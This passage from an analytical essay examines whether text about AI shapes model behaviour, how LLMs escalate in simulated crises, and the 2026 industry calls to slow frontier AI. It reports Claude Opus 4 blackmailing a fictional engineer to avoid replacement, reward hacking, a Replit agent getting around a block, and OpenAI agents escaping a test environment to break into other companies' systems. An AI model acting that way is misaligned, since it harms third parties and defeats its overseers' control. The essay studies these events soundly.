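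In March 2026, OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on a more capable model, similar in size to its o4-mini, and described the results in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* One copy of the model trained on 230,000 of the same good documents, one on 230,000 bad ones and one on neither. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions, the copies still differed in the expected order, though by less than in the original study. In realistic conversations, the good and bad documents had similar effects, and both copies did at least as well as the third. When the copies acted as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly.

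In an earlier Anthropic experiment, Hu (2025) trained Claude on fake documents that described it as a habitual reward hacker, meaning a model that often exploits flaws in how tasks are graded. Claude then exploited such flaws more often, but ordinary post-training removed most of the increase.

### Anthropic's account of Claude

In 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. Anthropic later traced this to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", in a post quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also said that stories of AI rebellion could lead real AI systems to rebel, according to *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*.

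The company's researchers give a fuller explanation in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They report that Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats, while the blackmail test had the model act on its own with access to email. They think Claude treated the unfamiliar test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction would. In a related test about sabotaging research, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

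Anthropic then trained experimental models on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and on stories about admirable AI. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and the stories did not have to be about blackmail for this to happen. In a further experiment, the benefit of the documents about principles lasted through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training.

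This is good evidence that text about AI can change a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail, because such text could reduce blackmail even if science fiction hadn't caused it. A direct test would be to retrain Claude without the fiction, which Kutasov and colleagues do not report doing. They also attribute the blackmail partly to Anthropic's own safety training.

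OpenAI's weaker results are consistent with Anthropic's because the experiments differed. Anthropic's documents described Claude itself and explained the reasons for good conduct, and when Anthropic tested whether the effect persisted, the later training also rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI used stories about AI in general, followed by training unrelated to safety. A typical published forecast is more like OpenAI's documents, because it seldom describes a particular model by name.

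### Whether the behaviour would arise anyway

*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, which AI Futures Project published before the 2026 experiments, responds to the charge that the group's "AI 2027" scenario might teach AI to misbehave. It argues that post-training has far more influence than pretraining, and that rewarding a model for solving hard problems will teach it to value success and power regardless of what it has read. It cites an AI agent at the software company Replit that edited a file after users had told it not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate program to get around the block and then tried to talk users into making the change. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks could learn to do this without reading stories about rebellious machines.

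They also call any single text "a drop in the ocean", and a rough calculation supports this. A scenario of 50,000 tokens (an invented figure) would make up one ten-millionth of a training set of 500 billion tokens. The bad examples in Tice and colleagues' experiment contained about as many tokens as 100,000 such scenarios. A famous scenario has more weight than this, because other people summarise and argue about it, but still very little compared with a century of science fiction.

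Published text could make dangerous behaviour arrive sooner or happen more often, even if it would arise anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model handles 100,000 sensitive tasks a day and would sabotage one in 10 million. The first sabotage would come after about 100 days on average. If the model's training text doubled the rate, that average would fall to 50 days, leaving engineers half as long to find a defence. This possibility is a reason to care about the combined effect of all writing on AI, but not to blame any one author.

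Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the effect, calls it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. He also points out that much of the misbehaviour seen in models closely matches what researchers had already predicted online. The match alone doesn't show whether the predictions were good or the models learned from them.

### The literature on escalation

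A narrower version of the idea might explain why models rarely back down in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues suggested that international relations scholars write mostly about how countries escalate, and that models trained on their work may have picked up the same emphasis. They said future experiments would have to test this.

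Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that the classic nuclear strategists analysed threats and resolve, while few people have written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after limited use. They add that governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials express their doubts in private meetings that no model can learn from. They urge strategists to write more about restraint, partly because models will be trained on it.

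The argument is plausible, but historians have written a great deal about crises that ended peacefully, especially the Cuban missile crisis. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University told Politico that "we don't really know why" models escalate, according to The Decoder, though her team also suspects that the training text contributes.

No published experiment appears to have tested the hypothesis by changing how much of this literature a model learns from. The closest studies change something else. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and altered its instructions and settings:

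| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Add a summary, under 50 words, of research on escalation | 8% |
| Ask the model to weigh its goals against the risk of provoking others | 28% |
| Remove nearly all randomness from its choice of words | 48% |
| Ask the model to consider ways to de-escalate before acting | 57% |

The model evidently could de-escalate when asked, so its training text had not kept it from learning how. The effect of randomness suggests another cause. A nuclear attack scores 60 points in this game and the most peaceful action scores −2, so a few erratic choices can raise the average a lot.

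*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) provides indirect evidence that learned associations matter. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on whether to destroy an opponent that could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Gemini Pro 3.1 recommended one in 53% of English runs and 13% of Japanese ones. In a separate test with an English prompt, telling Claude to reason in Japanese instead of English cut launch recommendations from 93% to 37%.

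Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons reflects the memory of their victims. But Claude's launches also fell to zero in French when its side was winning, and the other five models launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent could not inspect the training text, and safety training may also work differently across languages.

Later training is a rival explanation for why models escalate. According to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, the most aggressive model in Rivera and colleagues' study was the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers. This suggests that later training can restrain escalation, although one model is weak evidence. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne raises the opposite possibility, that training may leave a model able to escalate but unable to surrender.

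Researchers could now run the missing experiment, because Elbaum and Panter's game works with a model about the size of those that Tice and colleagues trained and released. They could train one copy of such a model on extra text about deterrence and threats, train another on the same amount of text about compromise and ending wars, and have both play the game.

### Withholding warnings or adding better text

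An author who withholds a warning to protect future models changes the training text only slightly and loses whatever good the warning might do among human readers. Developers can get a larger benefit without anyone withholding warnings. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding examples of AI behaving well worked better than removing nearly everything about AI, perhaps because many of the added examples showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, which gave the model an example to follow that removing text could not provide.

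Adding text late in pretraining worked almost as well as adding it throughout, so a company can try this on an existing model. Adding the text lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. OpenAI also warns that a model trained on such documents might become better at recognising tests instead of behaving better outside them.

Filtering still makes sense for some material. A detailed account of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model tell when they are watching, and it does little to inform the public debate about war. Developers can leave such documents out of the training text without stopping people from reading them. There is less reason to hold back a scenario about AI and war, but it could give equal detail on how an AI system or a government might avert disaster.

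### Forecasts made by language models

Language models now make forecasts as well as learn from them. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the summer of 2024, several generations of models ago. The average squared error was 0.122 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.121 for the combined forecasts of members of the public and 0.096 for superforecasters. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The paper lists self-fulfilling predictions among the problems that better models will bring. A survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), still leaves the effect of forecasts on outcomes to future research.

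Anyone can criticise the single text of a public forecast, but a model can privately give similar answers to thousands of people, none of whom knows how many others are acting on the same estimate. When that estimate is wrong, their mistakes coincide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rival governments each have a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that war is near and putting their forces on alert. Both will do so 4% of the time if they rely on separate analysts whose errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they rely on the same model and get the same answer. Sharing a model lowers the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake from 36% to 20%, but two simultaneous alerts are likely to be more dangerous than one.

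Real models fall between these extremes. Different companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models probably share some errors. But even one model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. There is no well-documented case of rival governments acting on the same model's forecast of war.

A forecasting model may learn to steer events to improve its score if it is trained on live forecasts that people have acted on. Training on questions about past events avoids this risk because the model cannot change those outcomes. A company that trains on live forecasts could reduce the risk by excluding questions whose outcomes the model's own users could have changed.

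## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI

In the second half of 2026, many people who build frontier AI publicly asked for a slower pace. Their calls are the best recent test of the three views, because the warnings were public, their dates are known, and some of those who issued them could delay a model themselves. They warned mainly about losing control of AI, not about war. American officials answered that the United States could not pause because China would not.

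### From the July statement to Amodei's second essay

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, alarm had been building since April, when Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit old, hidden flaws in widely used software. In June the company called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, trying to raise their score on a test, had escaped the closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems.

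A week later, on 28 July, employees of several rival AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The published list has 1,171 names, and other counts from that week exceed 1,200. The signatories warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which AI's abilities could advance beyond what anyone can understand or control. They asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development deliberately. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

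The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to one count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had helped shape its wording. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the wording was too soft. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security breaches or the end of humanity, so people with very different fears could sign.

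Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes how the next burst of warnings began in September. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued against a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause".

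On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk also agreed that AI development needed to slow down, although hardly anyone from his company xAI had signed in July. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* counts Google among the companies whose leaders agreed within a day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had replied publicly on the day Amodei's essay appeared.

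By the following week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company over the agreement, alleging that a coordinated slowdown would reduce the value of their AI subscriptions (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)). On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which outlined legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

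### Decisions and releases

Endorsing a slower pace requires little of a company. The following decisions required more, because each one held back a model, a training run or a share sale, or gave outsiders access.

| When in 2026 | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| June and July | US government has Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks | Export controls |
| Summer | US government makes OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 | Abilities similar to those of Anthropic's models |
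| July | OpenAI pauses some of its model training | The break-ins by its own agents |
| September | Anthropic admits outside evaluators, and OpenAI promises to | Checking that companies keep their safety commitments |
| September | OpenAI postpones its stock market listing | Safety concerns |
| September | OpenAI pauses training again | A second escape by its agents |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks | Time to improve security and alignment |
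| Announced 30 November | Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | A first step towards a speed limit on self-improvement |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic pauses general release of new advanced models | Letting safety measures keep up |

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would cut it nearly in half.

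The 14-day wait is a smaller sacrifice. If each frontier model took 120 days to build with the help of the one before (an invented figure), the wait would stretch the cycle to 134 days and slow progress by about 10%. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as a year earlier. With a 10% slowdown, it would still be developing AI about 1.8 times as quickly as a year earlier.

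Releases continued through the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, about two months after Amodei's first essay, along with Mythos 5.2, a version for approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Three weeks later, Eadicicco (2026) reported the pause on general releases in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis was scoring in November. Users therefore got better models while the companies were calling for a slower pace. The training delay may affect what users get in 2027, but a company that uses the time to prepare a better training run could make up some of the lost progress.

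### Legislation and talks with China

In early December 2026, no federal law required AI companies to slow down or to admit outside evaluators. California, New York and Illinois had passed transparency laws with Anthropic's support. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had argued for going further than these laws, with compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and government power to block dangerous ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier as a whole. Calls for restrictions are growing, and Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but President Trump could veto a bill.

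The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

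Amodei writes that the accord recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed 17 days earlier. This is only weak evidence that his proposal influenced the accord, because he is judging the similarity to his own idea, and audits were commonly proposed well before September.

In September, while Trump was hosting a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. A hotline could help prevent a war that begins with a misunderstood accident, but it does not slow anyone's research. Amodei thinks the easiest agreement to reach would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He considers joint standards for testing models harder, and a limit on self-improvement harder still. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left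 each country its deterrent. However, a rival's automated research is much harder to count than its missiles.

Amodei also wants to keep restricting China's access to chips, and his second essay backs three bills to do so (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He is therefore asking Washington to negotiate a slowdown with Beijing while also imposing one on China. The controls may give Beijing a reason to bargain, but they may also persuade it that talk of safety is a way to keep China behind, much as the White House's AI Action Plan made things harder for Chinese advocates of guardrails.

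### What moved people

In June, Amodei acknowledged that forecasts had achieved little. He wrote that Anthropic and other advocates of caution could see where AI was heading, but that most policymakers and companies were hard to convince while AI still looked like the latest consumer app. He credited the change to AI's demonstrated abilities, above all the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview.

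In September he gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is a simple risk model that combines a trend in capability with behaviour that would have been speculative without the incident.

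Amodei also says that slowing AI made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because researchers could learn little about alignment from such weak models. By his account, the call for restraint persuaded him in 2026 because the technology had changed. His company was a market leader by then, so he also had more to lose by slowing down.

Altman called the July break-ins the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said they had forced OpenAI to pause training. Martin lists the break-ins first among the causes of the shift in opinion, followed by an Anthropic report on attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research, and then the cumulative effect of scientists' warnings and people's own experience of AI. The near-boarding of a Chinese ship after an AI error did not cause the September essays, since CNN revealed it only on 18 September.

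Hubinger's and Coxon's decisions about whether to stay at Anthropic seem to have depended less on the probability of extinction than on what each thought the company could do about the danger. Hubinger endorsed Coxon's warning and put the risk above 10%, but stayed, believing that the company was "trying its best". Coxon thought it was acting irresponsibly and left.

In his second essay, Amodei argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how developers and governments behave, and he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Conditional forecasts rest on the same reasoning, though he does not quantify how much a six-week delay or a team of evaluators would reduce the risk.

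Events also influenced forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of "AI 2027", revised his published probabilities for different futures largely because of the July statement, and became more hopeful. He learned from it that more people inside the companies wanted the option of slowing down than he had assumed.

Publication probably mattered most by showing researchers who were privately afraid that rivals felt the same, which a secret memo to one company's board could not have done. The companies faced what both Axios and Martin call a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be safer if all slowed down, but each loses by slowing alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate.

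### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March and still chairs the president's council of science advisers, replied to the companies within a day or so of Amodei's essay. He wrote that they were the frontier, so they could slow down whenever they liked. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, quotes his demand that they stop seeking an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed any approval process that would replace product liability, the rule that companies pay for harm their products do. If the companies insisted on rules of their own design, he would see it as "just another bid for regulatory capture", an industry's control of the rules meant to restrain it (The Patriot Post, *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, 2026). Sacks also questioned whether METR, the evaluation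 group that Amodei had suggested, was independent of Anthropic.

Others besides Sacks supported the charge. The administration called the request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. The leading company has an interest in a rule that preserves the current ranking. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

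Regulation can also burden smaller companies more than large ones. A hypothetical $20 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. Amodei's June proposal partly addresses this by covering only models above a threshold of computing power, which most startups would not reach. However, the rules would still burden a challenger just as it began to catch up.

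The companies' reply is based partly on what they did without an exemption. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one, or for a law, before working on safety. Anthropic let evaluators in and delayed its own training while its rivals remained free to continue theirs. Amodei's second essay says that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued, which is close to what Sacks wanted on liability. Amodei also wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than Washington's, which would be an odd request if Anthropic were seeking one convenient set of rules.

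Sacks advised the companies to slow down separately, which avoids the legal problem but not the prisoner's dilemma. The consumers' lawsuit shows why the companies wanted protection before agreeing to anything. According to Vanderpool's summary of the complaint, the plaintiffs cite the July statement as evidence that the coordination began months before Amodei's essay. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their case from the companies' public remarks. A public call to slow down can therefore make slowing down legally riskier for the people who issue it, at least until a court rules or Congress acts.

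A company may gain from its proposals and still fear the danger it describes, so its self-interest does not show that it is lying. Conduct that costs it money is better evidence of its motives. Anthropic's training delay and OpenAI's postponed listing are both evidence against a purely cynical reading, but OpenAI's lobbying supports that reading. New York legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts, while its leaders were calling for outside restraint.

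### How the three views fared

If warnings speed up development, companies should have moved faster and governments should have removed obstacles after insiders said self-improving AI might be close. Bessent's answer and the White House accord fit this expectation, and development at Anthropic did speed up. But Amodei dates the acceleration to about the start of summer, before he and others issued most of these warnings, and attributes it to AI's growing role in AI research. No account of these months identifies a budget or release that the warnings brought forward, or a Chinese decision to go faster because of them. Officials cited China as a reason to refuse a pause, which maintained the existing pace but did not increase it.

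Anthropic's founding supports this view better than the events of 2026 do. According to Amodei, the company grew out of his belief that careful developers could reduce AI's risks. He also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and drawing others along. Fear of AI thus helped create one of the companies now leading its development, although the founders' private convictions may have mattered more than any published forecast.

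People who think warnings restrain development would have expected delays, rules and negotiations. There were some of each, but mainly where one company or government could act alone. Anthropic, for example, could admit evaluators and postpone its own training without anyone else's consent. Limiting the whole frontier would require agreement from competitors, Congress and eventually the Chinese government, and none of them had agreed to a limit by December. This is what one would expect if readers believe a warning but doubt that their rivals will act on it.

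If forecasts change little, decisions will follow events and business will otherwise continue as usual. Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed escapes by its own agents, the government restricted models because of what they could do, and the companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic's delay fits less well, since Amodei says that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one prompted it. A sceptic could call the delay ordinary prudence by a company protecting a valuable product from theft.

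Amodei both made the forecast and ran the company, so he could have acted on the forecast without publishing it. The delay is therefore better evidence that forecasts guide decisions than that publishing them does. Anthropic's internal plans could help show whether publication mattered. If the company had scheduled the delay before July, the public calls did not cause it. If it scheduled the delay only after rivals had endorsed a slower pace in September, the calls may have made the delay easier to accept.
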